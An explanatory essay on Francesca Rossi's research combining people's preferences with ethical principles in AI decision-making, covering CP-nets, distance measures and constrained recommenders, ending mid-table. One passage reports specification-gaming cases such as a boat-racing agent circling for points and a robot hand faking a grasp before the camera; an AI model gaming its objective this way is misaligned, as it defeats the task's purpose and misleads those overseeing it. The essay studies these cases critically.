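# Francesca Rossi on value alignment: combining preferences with ethical principles

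## Why Rossi holds that preferences are not enough

Francesca Rossi is a computer scientist who taught at the University of Padova before moving to IBM, where she works on AI ethics. Since 2015 she has argued that an AI system needs to be guided both by people's preferences and by separate ethical principles that limit how it may satisfy those preferences. She uses "value alignment" to mean reaching a goal that a person has set while respecting the values that apply to the task.

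Rossi came to value alignment from the mathematics of choice. She describes her research interests as moving over the years from logic programming and constraint solving to preferences and finally to preference aggregation. A constraint solver searches for a solution that meets every stated restriction, such as a timetable in which no lecturer has to be in two rooms at once. Preference aggregation combines several people's rankings into one decision, as in an election.

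Rossi's work on ethics took shape in a project that ran from 2015 to 2018, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute's grant record, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, puts the grant at $275,000. Her project slides of the same title list four partners: Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement; John Tasioulas, a philosopher at King's College London; Kristen Brent Venable of Tulane University, who works on preferences and constraints; and Brian Williams of MIT, who works on robotics and scheduling under uncertainty. Rossi also wrote about the subject for general readers in a Washington Post article of November 2015. Conn (2015), in *From the WP*, sums up its aim as machines that are trustworthy and that the people working with them actually trust.

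Preferences are a person's own ranking of the options, which the person states or a system learns from choices and feedback. They may be comparisons (this film over that one) or scores (five stars, two stars). Ethical principles are priorities that come from outside the person's own wishes, such as moral rules, laws and professional duties. A constraint restricts which outcomes are acceptable. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* that an outcome either satisfies or violates a hard constraint, but can satisfy a soft one to different degrees. A rule against killing is hard because it removes every plan in which somebody dies. A hard constraint is therefore a soft one with only two levels, which is why Rossi could hope to write ethical principles and preferences in the same formal language.

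There are also two ways to put either kind of guide into a machine. In a symbolic (top-down) method, people write explicit rules and the machine reasons with them. In a data-driven (bottom-up) method, the machine learns how to behave from examples or rewards. A parent setting up a film service for a child could write "nothing rated above 12", or could mark twenty films as suitable or unsuitable and let the software generalise. In *Moral Preferences*, a set of slides from 2016, Rossi wrote that rules for every situation work only in very narrow domains, and that a machine that learns by watching people could miss basic principles. She therefore asked how to combine the two methods.

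### The argument in four premises

Rossi nowhere numbers the steps of her case, but the grant, the slides and the papers of 2016 and 2018 rest on the same four claims:

1. People decide by their own preferences and also by priorities from outside them.
2. Satisfying one person's preferences, or aggregating those of a group, can give an unethical result.
3. People will not trust machines that ignore ethical limits.
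4. Explicit principles let a machine explain itself and reach agreement with humans.

She concludes that a machine should represent both preferences and principles, keep them distinct, and give the principles priority.

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) supports the first premise with everyday examples. A person has tastes in food, but a diet prescribed by a doctor overrides them. A driver would like to get home sooner, but the law sets a speed limit. This is hard to dispute as a description of people, but applying it to machines requires assuming that a machine deciding for people should decide roughly as they do. Rossi and Mattei are unsure of this assumption. They ask whether human values suit machines, which have capabilities that people don't and lack the guilt and empathy that restrain people.

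In decision theory, a preference ordering counts as rational if it is transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. Transitivity does not concern right and wrong, so, as Rossi puts it, "Rationality does not imply morality." Her example is a butler robot that should prepare dinner but should not cook the cat when the fridge is empty. The robot's preferences could be transitive even if it ranked cooking the cat above serving no dinner.

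Combining the preferences of a group does not ensure an ethical choice either. In her slides, Rossi lists the properties that theorists want from a voting rule, including unanimity, fairness and resistance to strategic voting, and observes that ethics is not among them. Unanimity can even force an unethical choice, because it requires the rule to select any option that every voter puts first. If all three passengers in a self-driving car would rather go 60 past a school than arrive late, a voting rule with this property has to choose 60.

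The third premise is about trust. The grant summary predicts that people would accept machines more readily if the machines behaved as ethically as other humans in the same setting, and the slides say that autonomous systems should behave ethically "or we won't let them be autonomous". Rossi was still discussing trust in October 2026, when Covato (2026) interviewed her for *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* ("Whoever can build trust will win the AI challenge"). But Greene and colleagues offer no survey or experiment to support the prediction about acceptance, which is a claim about human psychology. It may well be true of a machine that has visibly done something wrong. It is less obvious that people need to know a machine's principles before they rely on it, since they readily take taxis without asking about the driver's moral views.

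The fourth premise has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, principles make it easier for a machine to explain its behaviour in terms that humans understand, and shared principles make consensus or compromise easier when humans and machines decide together. In the strong version, which also appears in Greene and colleagues, an agent could not explain its behaviour at all without an internal representation of moral values and an engine for reasoning about them. This is in tension with the neuroscience in the same paper. Greene and his co-authors write that humans have no "ethical subroutine" and that moral judgement draws on the whole brain, yet humans regularly explain their behaviour to one another. The weak version is enough to support Rossi's conclusion, but it makes explicit principles helpful rather than strictly necessary.

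Rossi would keep preferences and ethical principles distinct even though they are the same kind of mathematical object. Her slides define an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions, that is, a ranking in which some pairs of actions may be incomparable. She remarks that this is "not that different from what preferences define". They differ in where the ranking comes from and which one takes priority. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), an abstract that Rossi wrote with Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable, states that when the two conflict, the principles should override the decision maker's preferences.

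The obvious way to combine ethical principles with preferences can leave no best option, even when there are only three options. This method follows the principles wherever they rank two options and uses preferences only where the principles don't rank them. Suppose the principles rank A above B and do not compare either with C, while the person prefers B to C and C to A. The combined ranking then puts A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle, although neither ranking contains one by itself. In her slides, Rossi asks how to combine the two orderings and which properties the combination should have. She presents this as an open research question, and the possibility of such cycles is one reason it isn't trivial.

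### Putting ethics into a group decision

The 2016 paper with Greene applies these ideas to groups of humans and machines that must choose together. In the standard setup, each agent ranks a shared set of possible outcomes, and an aggregation rule picks the one that best satisfies the rankings. Greene and colleagues propose replacing aggregation with an operation they call fusion, meant to ensure that the agents' preferences are consistent with their moral values and do not override ethical principles.

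Their design has several parts. Hard constraints state the basic ethical "laws". Common-sense morality enters as a further set of constraints with an order of priority, some of which apply only in certain contexts, and a conflict resolution engine settles clashes between them. Some constraints are overridable, for cases in which one bad action still leads to overall good. The last part deals with uncertainty. A car on a public road can never bring the chance of hitting somebody down to zero, so a strictly hard rule against it would keep the car parked. The authors therefore borrow the chance constraint from engineering, which bounds the risk of a violation instead of forbidding it outright:

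P(the plan violates the law) ≤ δ

Here δ is a small number fixed in advance. The solver may consider only plans that stay under the bound, and it can search those for the one people like best. Somebody has to choose δ, and that is itself an ethical choice.

Greene and colleagues ask whether ethical principles could be modeled as the preferences of an extra "dummy agent". Under simple plurality voting, four people who favor an unethical option would outvote one dummy agent, so principles would lose the priority Rossi gives them. To keep that priority, the dummy agent would need a veto, which would make it a hard constraint. But Greene and colleagues note that values and principles often come in degrees, as preferences do, and a constraint that only admits or rejects options ignores those degrees. They leave the question open.

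Rossi's *Moral Preferences* slides include a diagram of where ethics could enter collective decision-making. In the ordinary case, a voting rule combines four preference orderings into a collective decision. In the moral version, each agent also has an ethical ordering, and the group has shared ethical principles and a social ethics ordering. If each agent corrects its ranking by its own ethics and then votes, an option that breaks a shared principle can still win, provided that enough agents' private ethics permit it. The group can prevent this by striking out forbidden options before the vote, but its members must first agree on what to forbid. Rossi also suggests that, under any such procedure, if one individual moves to a more moral ranking, the collective choice should become more moral, or at least no less moral.

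The paper, which won an award in a conference track for speculative ideas, contains no fusion algorithm and no experiment. A rule such as "don't lie" does not mention machine movements or outputs, so the machine must first work out which of its possible messages would count as lying. Greene and colleagues suspect that this takes something like general intelligence. Rules also fail in two ways that Aristotle described. Sometimes following a rule to the letter gives an unacceptable result, and sometimes no rule covers a case because nobody foresaw it. Aristotle's answer was a judge with the virtue of equity, who corrects or supplements the law. Greene and colleagues would like to build something similar into machines but do not yet know how. This difficulty affects Rossi's conclusion, because if principles always take priority over preferences, a badly drafted principle does too.

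### From trust to specification gaming

By 2018 Rossi's motive had shifted. Rossi and Mattei observe that a useful AI system needs freedom because it will meet situations its designers did not foresee and must find its own way to the goal, sometimes one that no human had thought of. They cite the unexpected move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol. But the same freedom lets a system reach its goal in ways that the people affected would not accept. They use the term "ethically bounded AI" for a system that is free to choose how to reach its goal, but only within ethical limits.

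Their evidence is DeepMind researchers' list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally specified but defeats the goal's purpose. In a boat-racing game, a program trained by reward kept circling to hit the same targets, which raised its score without finishing the race. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which the test accepted as correctly sorted. A system for stacking Lego was rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of lifting it. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

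These cases make the worry much more concrete than the trust argument did. They show that optimising a stated objective can go badly wrong without any malice, because the designers left something out. Ethical limits are one of the things designers may leave out, but it is less clear that these cases show a need for ethics. Returning an empty list, for example, is not immoral, and the natural fix is a better test.

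Two other examples in the same paper support Rossi's case better. A film recommender may earn high ratings by showing children films that their parents would forbid. A doctor may not want a decision support system to recommend a drug that typically works, because the drug harms the patient's quality of life. The reward signal is accurate in both cases, since the children do like the films and the drug does work, but a consideration from outside the reward should still settle the matter. Rossi and Mattei's list of open challenges includes determining which considerations those should be and who decides.

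### Would informed preferences already be moral?

One could reply to the second premise that preferences may look insufficient only because the machine has a crude version of them. People care about being decent as well as about dinner and speed. If a system knew everything a person would want when fully informed and after reflection, those preferences would already include moral concerns, and the system would not need a second guide.

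The blog post *“Moral” as a preference label* treats "moral" as a label that people put on some of their preferences, as part of a plan to synthesise a person's preferences into a single whole. It accepts that a taste for Abba or avocado should rank below human rights, but argues that designers should not build in this difference by hand. The ranking should come from the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of their preferences should count for more. *Moral Preferences* (Bortolotti and Jefferson, 2016), a short response to a paper by Etzioni, lends some philosophical support by arguing that satisfying one's preferences is compatible with living up to one's moral standards, and that acting morally need not involve self-sacrifice.

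The reply that better knowledge of preferences would be enough succeeds against some of Rossi's examples. The butler robot's owner does not want to eat the cat and would have said so if asked, so a robot that cooks it has misread its owner's preferences. The diet example is similar, since the doctor is protecting something the patient presumably wants anyway. The same reply works for most of the specification gaming list.

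The appeal to informed preferences does much worse where the harm falls on someone else. Rossi's slides also mention a self-driving car that must not run over pedestrians in order to arrive on time, and a healthcare system that should not suggest a therapy only because it is the cheapest. A passenger can know the exact risk to pedestrians and still prefer to save ten minutes. The reply works only if full information makes people care about strangers, a substantial claim about human nature that calling preferences "informed" does not establish. Bortolotti and Jefferson do not establish it either, because they show that preferences and morality can agree, whereas Rossi needs only that they sometimes do not. The reply also faces a practical problem, since no system has access to anyone's fully informed preferences, only to the commands, ratings and clicks that premise 2 is about.

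Rossi also uses meta-preferences, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Her slides quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in 1974 that "morality requires judgment over preferences", and she treats a moral code as a ranking of whole preference orderings from better to worse. The two sides disagree about whose ranking it is. In the blog post it belongs to the person, and the priority it gives to moral preferences is only as strong as that person's belief in it. For Rossi it can come from a law or a shared principle, and it binds the passenger in a hurry whether or not he endorses it on reflection. Anyone who thinks speed limits should apply to people who disagree with them has a reason to side with Rossi.

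### What the field did instead

Most research on value alignment has used preferences to represent human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and scored each against a list of questions about its conception of values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles. Some 87% relied on maximising a utility function, a number that scores how good each outcome is. Smart and colleagues call this approach "preferentist", a term they take from Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors. The approach assumes, among other things, that preferences represent human values adequately, which Rossi rejects in her second premise.

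The audit covers one large and influential part of the field, because it sampled papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about training systems on human feedback. Papers that cite such works are likely to use preferences, and logic-based research like Rossi's had less reason to cite them. The readers agreed more often on whether a paper used preferences or principles (about 86% of the time) than on whether it defined values at all (75%), so the 82% figure is more reliable than the 79%. The 9% figure may overstate the use of principles, because one of Smart and colleagues' examples of a principled basis is social choice theory, which in Rossi's usage is the theory of aggregating preferences.

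Smart and colleagues draw a different conclusion from this than Rossi does. They want alignment research to learn from anthropology and to treat values as things that particular communities build in particular circumstances, and they are wary of abstract universals. They would probably see a short list of hard ethical laws, the first ingredient of the 2016 fusion proposal, as another version of the same mistake.

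## Writing preferences and principles in one logical language

Rossi notes in her slides that an ethical theory ranks actions much as preferences rank options. From 2017, she and several co-authors built research on this idea. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) conjecture that because principles and preferences are both "priority orderings over the possible decisions", a formalism made to store one can also store the other. If so, a program can measure how far apart the two are and look for a decision that respects both.

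The alternative was to train a machine-learning system on moral dilemmas and their solutions. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable worried that such a system could not explain why it rated one action as more ethical than another, and that biased or narrow examples would make its ratings biased or narrow too.

### CP-nets

A complete ranking is rarely practical to write down, since ten yes/no choices give 1,024 possible outcomes. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) proposed an easier method, in which a person says which value they prefer for each feature of the decision and which other features that preference depends on. These statements form a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each statement holds "all else being equal", so it compares only outcomes that differ in that one feature. For example, someone who says that a round table is better than a square one usually means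 a round table of similar size, wood and price.

Rossi explains CP-nets with a dinner that has three features: main course, wine and fruit. The person's preferences take four lines:

- fish over meat
- with fish, white wine over red
- with meat, red wine over white
- peaches over strawberries

These lines rank the eight possible dinners through worsening flips, each of which changes only one feature to a less preferred value. One dinner is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. The best dinner is fish, white wine and peaches. Changing the white wine to red makes it worse, because this person prefers white wine with fish. Changing the fish to meat makes it worse again, even though red wine suits meat, because this person prefers fish whatever the wine. Now that the main course is meat, going back to white wine is a third worsening flip.

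Some pairs of dinners are incomparable because no chain of worsening flips connects them in either direction. For example, fish with red wine and peaches has the better fruit, but fish with white wine and strawberries has the better wine. The four lines rank 22 of the 28 pairs of dinners and leave the other 6 incomparable.

Finding the best dinner is easy as long as the dependencies contain no loops. The program handles each feature after the ones it depends on and picks the preferred value: fish, then white wine, then peaches. But comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be very slow, because the program may have to search a huge number of chains. Loreggia and colleagues admit that this may be unacceptable when a machine must choose quickly between two options that are both catastrophic in some way.

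CP-nets also cannot express some orderings, including one that matters a great deal for Rossi's project. Suppose a car should hurt nobody rather than somebody, and arrive on time rather than late, but safety always matters more. It can either arrive on time and hurt a pedestrian, or arrive late and hurt nobody. The first two preferences leave these options incomparable because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, all-else-equal statements do not specify trade-offs. A designer could force the right answer by adding a preference for arriving late if the car has hurt somebody, but nobody actually holds that preference. Rossi's slides mention an extension, TCP-nets, in which people can also state that one feature matters more than another. Her papers on measuring the distance between preferences and principles use basic CP-nets.

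### Which formalism suits which ethical theory

Loreggia and colleagues suggest using hard constraints rather than CP-nets for theories of duty, such as Kant's. An action is impermissible if it breaks any constraint, permissible if it meets them all, and obligatory if it is the only action that does. They concede that Kant's own criteria look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations of features, and suggest writing a separate constraint problem for each domain.

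For utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total utility, they suggest weighted constraints. These assign a cost to each shortfall, and the option with the lowest total cost has the highest utility. They also discuss fuzzy constraints, which rank an option by its lowest score. The two methods can rank the same options differently, so choosing between them means taking a position in ethics. For example, suppose one option scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three ethical requirements, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The first ranks higher when the scores are added (2.0 to 1.8), but the second ranks higher under fuzzy constraints (0.6 to 0.2).

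CP-nets suit theories that rank actions without saying how much better one is than another, because they need no numbers. They also let preferences depend on conditions. Loreggia and colleagues see this as an advantage because people's judgements vary with context in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one.

Conditions also help with a weakness of hard constraints, which give no guidance once somebody has broken a rule. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020), which Rossi co-wrote, treats an obligation as a social preference for compliance over violation. Its example is a town that forbids dogs, requires a fence around any house that has a dog anyway, and forbids fences where there is no dog. As a CP-net, these rules rank all four cases. No dog and no fence is best, then a fence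 without a dog, then a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence is worst. The town also has a rule that residents may keep a cat or not, which the paper models as indifference. It has no rule about bobcats, so the paper treats having one and not having one as incomparable. This makes the shared-structure premise more plausible for laws and regulations, where rules of the form "if you break this rule, at least do that" are common.

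### Measuring how far preferences stray from principles

Once preferences and principles are both written as CP-nets, the next step is to measure how badly they conflict. Drawing on Amartya Sen's idea that morality ranks whole preference orderings, Loreggia and colleagues propose choosing a reference "moral CP-net" and ranking other CP-nets by how close they are to it. This is narrower than Sen's idea, because two people whose CP-nets are equally far from the reference count as equally moral, regardless of where they differ from it.

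The natural measure is the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of outcomes that two rankings put in opposite order. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, extend it to rankings with incomparable pairs. Each pair of outcomes adds:

- 0 if both nets order it the same way, or neither orders it
- 1 if the nets order it in opposite ways
- a penalty p, at least 0.5 and less than 1, if only one net orders it

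Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net orders gives a distance between 0 and 1. This distance is hard to compute because there are so many pairs. Nine yes/no features give 130,816, and twenty give about 550 billion. Loreggia and colleagues also prove that no fast general method can determine even whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

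They therefore define an approximation called O-CPD. It needs a single order of the features in which every feature comes after the ones it depends on, in both nets. The method then sorts outcomes the way a dictionary sorts words, first by the first feature, then by the second, and so on. Each net now gives a complete ranking, and O-CPD is the share of pairs on which the two rankings disagree:

O-CPD(A, B) = KT(Lex(A), Lex(B)) / (2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1))

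Here m is the number of yes/no features, Lex(A) is the dictionary-style ranking for net A, and KT counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. The denominator is the total number of pairs. A program can compute this value from the preference tables without writing out the rankings, because each row where the nets differ reverses a known number of pairs.

An example, worked out here from the formula, illustrates the measure. A car trip has three independent yes/no features: whether the car speeds, whether it takes the motorway and whether the radio is on. The driver's net and the ethics net differ only on speeding, which the driver likes. There are 8 possible trips and 28 pairs of trips.

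| Position of speeding in the feature order | Reversed pairs | O-CPD |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 16/28 = 0.57 |
| Second | 8 | 8/28 = 0.29 |
| Last | 4 | 4/28 = 0.14 |

The driver and the ethics net have the same disagreement in every row of the table, but the number of pairs they rank in opposite order varies. When speeding comes first, the driver's ranking puts all four speeding trips above all four lawful ones, and the ethics ranking does the reverse, so they disagree about 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. When speeding comes last, they disagree only about the four pairs of trips that differ only in speeding.

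Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that O-CPD changes with the order of the features. They define a second approximation, I-CPD, that doesn't need a shared order and gives more weight to features that influence others. In the speeding example, I-CPD is 4/12, or 0.33, wherever speeding comes in the order, and the exact distance with p = 0.5 is 9/24, or 0.375. But both numbers would be the same if the driver and the ethics net disagreed about the radio instead, because neither measure accounts for how morally serious a disagreement is.

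### The two-threshold procedure

Rossi and Mattei describe how a machine would use the distance to make decisions:

1. Measure the distance between the person's CP-net and the ethics CP-net.
2. If it is below a first threshold, follow the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise, move down the person's ranking until a decision is an acceptable compromise with the principles, as defined by a second threshold.

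Suppose the first threshold is 0.2 and the machine uses O-CPD. If speeding comes first or second in the order, the driver fails the test and the machine looks for a compromise. If speeding comes last, the distance is 0.14, so the driver passes and the car speeds. It follows from the definitions that the result depends on a feature's position in the order, not its moral seriousness, though Rossi and her co-authors do not draw this conclusion.

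A designer could order the features by moral importance, with the most serious first. This is a reasonable fix when the features are independent, but it fails when a serious feature depends on context, because a feature has to come after everything it depends on. If the example used being late and passing a school instead of the motorway and the radio, and the driver wanted to speed only when both were true, speeding would have to come last. The two nets would then differ in a single row, and the distance between them would fall to 1/28, or about 0.04, even though the driver speeds past schools when late.

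The procedure also fits poorly with Rossi's view that principles override preferences when the two conflict. In step 2 the machine compares whole rankings, and principles override preferences only if the overall disagreement is large. Otherwise the machine follows the person's preferences without checking the chosen decision against the ethics net. The hard constraints that the 2017 paper recommends for duties would help, because a machine could first rule out speeding and then use the distance only for matters of degree.

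### Tests on random networks

Loreggia and colleagues had no real data on people's CP-nets, so they generated 1,000 random ones for each size from two to nine features. With nine features, computing the exact distance between two nets took about 33 seconds, while the approximations, O-CPD and I-CPD, took about 27 milliseconds. The researchers also took nets in threes and tested whether the approximations could identify which of two nets was closer to the third. O-CPD disagreed with the exact distance about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%, and these rates stayed fairly stable as the nets grew.

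That is a good result for a method that runs about 1,200 times faster. But tests on random nets can show only that the approximations track the Kendall tau distance, not whether that distance tracks moral disagreement. Random pairs also tend to be a moderate distance apart. A person who mostly respects the principles would be much closer to the ethics net, and the threshold has to separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones among such people.

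The group also evaluated the decision procedure in 2018 and found that requiring decisions to conform to the ethical principles did not make them significantly worse by the person's own preferences. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues cite this work in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* to argue that a system can stay within ethical bounds and still respond to its user. However, how much the user gives up must depend partly on the second threshold, since the user gives up little when it is loose.

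To speed up the calculation further, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained a neural network to predict the exact Kendall tau distance between two CP-nets, again using random nets. With seven features, its average error was about 0.025 and each comparison took 0.138 milliseconds, compared with 0.037 and 4.65 milliseconds for I-CPD.

CPMetric did slightly worse than I-CPD at deciding which of two nets is closer to a third, a task its makers consider necessary for value alignment. In the tests Loreggia and colleagues ran for *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, CPMetric was right about 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the number of features, while I-CPD was right about 90% to 93%. They suspect that the direction of the errors matters, because two small errors can reverse the answer if the network overestimates one distance and underestimates the other.

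CPMetric also brings back some of the opacity that the 2017 paper's approach was meant to avoid. People can still read both CP-nets and see where they differ. But if a machine overrides someone's preferences because the network estimated the distance at 0.21 and the threshold was 0.2, it cannot show how the network calculated the distance.

### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise an objection more basic than the choice of distance. They call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Values such as honesty, health and beauty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system that stores only the preferences will struggle to predict what they would endorse in a new situation.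 For example, two drivers may both prefer keeping to the speed limit over speeding, one because she worries about children and the other because he worries about fines. Their CP-nets are identical, but they would behave differently on a road without cameras. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values.

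Rossi has a good reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow normative standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such standards come from outside the user's wishes, so they are ethical principles in Rossi's sense. They even recommend CP-nets, among other formalisms, for people whose preferences are incomplete. They also model a human decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value, combines the evaluations into a ranking that may have gaps, and then decides. Rossi could say that a CP-net records the result of the second stage. She would then be claiming only that moral reasoning produces a ranking, leaving open what the reasoning consists of.

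The reply works less well for O-CPD, because O-CPD ranks the options that a CP-net leaves incomparable. *Ethics2vec*, a separate attempt to find a common measure for human and machine values, gives the example of a medical agent that must consider both the value of a patient's life and the cost of treatment. A CP-net can leave a better but costlier treatment incomparable with a cheaper one. O-CPD ranks the two by whichever feature comes first in its order.

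The reply also weakens Rossi's claim that explicit principles let a machine explain itself. A car with an ethics net could explain that it slowed down because the net ranks lawful driving above speeding near a school, but not why speeding there is wrong. If the net had no feature for playgrounds, the car could not apply the same concern to them until somebody added one.

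## Learning the principles from examples and from people's judgements

To build a CP-net of ethical principles, somebody has to write the principles down, and people often can't. A parent may see at once that a film is wrong for a ten-year-old without being able to state the rule. In 2018 Rossi and her colleagues therefore built two systems that learn ethical limits from examples. She later worked with psychologists to study how people decide that a rule may be broken.

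### A recommender that learns a parent's limits

Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, describe a recommender that begins with a teaching phase. The system proposes options, and a teacher, such as a parent, marks each one as allowed or forbidden. From these marks the system learns to predict whether a new option is allowed. The teacher then leaves, and the system starts making real recommendations. Now it sees only the user's ratings, from which it learns to predict how much the user will like an option. It picks the option with the highest score:

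score = σ × predicted rating + (1 − σ) × predicted permission

The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the system follows only the teacher's limits, and at 1 it follows only the ratings.

This kind of system is called a contextual bandit. It repeatedly chooses among several options, given some facts about the situation, and gets feedback only on the option it chose. It must therefore divide its choices between options that have done well and options it has little data on. Balakrishnan and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the system keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with a wide range sometimes has the highest draw, so the system keeps learning about it.

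For their main test, they took the 100 most active users and the 1,000 most-rated films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and filled in missing ratings with estimates. MovieLens contains no parental limits, so they made some up. They gave each user an age, drawn at random to match US census figures, and wrote a table of the genres that each of seven age groups could see. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was. The system was given films marked as allowed or forbidden under these rules, but not the table itself.

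The results below are averages over five runs, each with 50,000 teaching examples and 50,000 recommendations. Regret is how far, on average, the system's reward fell short of the best it could have had.

| Weight on ratings (σ) | Regret | Forbidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 0.183 | 2,582 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,541 |

A comparison program that started with the table of limits made no forbidden recommendations and had a regret of 0.222. With 100,000 examples and σ at 0.25, the learning system also made no forbidden recommendations and had slightly lower regret.

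The formula explains why violations climb so steeply once σ passes 0.5. Ratings and permissions both run from 0 to 1. If the system predicted permissions perfectly, an allowed film would score at least 1 − σ and a forbidden film at most σ. With σ below 0.5, a forbidden film could never outscore an allowed one, however much the user would enjoy it. With σ above 0.5, a forbidden film that a child would love can outscore an allowed one that the child would find dull. The limits therefore have the priority that Rossi gives to principles only when σ is below 0.5, though Rossi and Mattei present the adjustable weight as useful flexibility.

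The film test was easier than a real family's account would be. At each step the system received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to, so it could send a horror film to an adult who liked horror. A recommender for one child can't send the film to someone else. No parent will mark 50,000 examples either, and with 5,000 the system still made 258 forbidden recommendations at σ = 0.25.

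The system learned the limits far better when it asked the teacher about options chosen at random than when it chose them by Thompson sampling, which Balakrishnan and colleagues had expected to work best. With 50,000 examples and σ at 0, it made 322 forbidden recommendations with Thompson sampling and 1 with random questions. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling favours options that have already earned approval, so the system asks too little about the forbidden ones.

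The same method did worse on a medical problem. Warfarin is a common blood thinner whose correct dose is hard to judge, and the system had to choose a low, medium or high dose from 39 facts about each patient. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two invented traits and a rule that patients with both should get no warfarin, because it would badly reduce their quality of life. Since the system was rewarded for picking the correct dose, obeying the rule always reduced its reward. At σ = 0.25 its regret was about the same as that of a program that had the rule, but it broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions. That error rate of 7.5% might be tolerable for films but hardly for a drug. The violations probably come from imperfect learning, since the system predicts permission as a weighted sum of patient traits, which can only roughly capture a rule about two traits occurring together.

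### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

Unlike recommending a film, many tasks involve long sequences of actions in which an early move determines what is possible later. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to such tasks, using the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if caught by a ghost. Eating a special capsule lets the player eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the ethical limit because it conflicts directly with getting a high score.

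They trained one policy, meaning a rule for choosing moves, on the game's own points. It averaged 1,676 points over 100 games, out of a possible 2,170 or so. They trained another on 100 demonstrations by a player that avoided eating ghosts, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a player's behaviour. The inferred rewards included a heavy penalty for eating a ghost. A policy trained on them ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, close to the 1,370 or so possible without eating any.

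A controller, which is a contextual bandit, then decides at every step which policy makes the next move. Its designer sets a weight λ, which works in the reverse direction from σ, so that only the learned limit counts at 1 and only the points count at 0. At moderate values, the controller learned to use the points policy while no ghost was edible, since the player could not break the rule then, and to switch to the ghost-avoiding policy as soon as one was. An observer can see which policy is being used at any moment, but not why that policy selects a particular move.

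The agent's behaviour changed abruptly as λ increased. It ate many ghosts up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The weights that Noothigattu and colleagues publish suggest why. Converted to game points, the learned penalty for eating a ghost is about 930, against a gain of 200. Counting only these immediate effects, a ghost stops being worth eating when λ reaches about 0.18, though the controller's estimates of later gains and losses can move that point. Since the penalty and gain are the same for every ghost, the agent gives them all up at nearly the same λ. A designer who chose 0.2 to give the rule some influence would get an agent that still ate many ghosts.

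Noothigattu and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a program instead of collecting them from people. The program lost 1,000 points for every ghost it ate, and they made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule already written down as a number. They leave to future work the harder case, in which different people demonstrate different ideas of good behaviour.

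*Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (2022), which Rossi wrote with Loreggia, Mattei and others, replaces the weighted combination of policies with a psychological model of how people choose between conflicting options. The model's choices resembled those of human participants more closely than choices based on a weighted average did.

### When people let a rule give way

Both 2018 systems take the limit as given and adjust only how much weight it gets. People, however, make exceptions to many rules. For example, they agree that nobody should jump a queue, but let a man who has dropped his spoon go ahead. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) set out to model this flexibility in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, which Rossi co-wrote. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in a queue at a deli,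 a bathroom or airport security, and judged whether various people could go ahead without waiting. The study used 25 scenarios in all.

The answers were rarely unanimous. The approximate shares who accepted some of the deli cases, from figures in the journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, were:

| Person who wants to skip the deli queue | Accepted by |
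|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| A diner who has dropped his spoon | 85% |
| A diner who wants more tap water | 56% |
| A diner who wants to buy another soda | 31% |
| A very hungry customer who has fasted for 24 hours | 31% |
| A customer who wants a sandwich | 21% |

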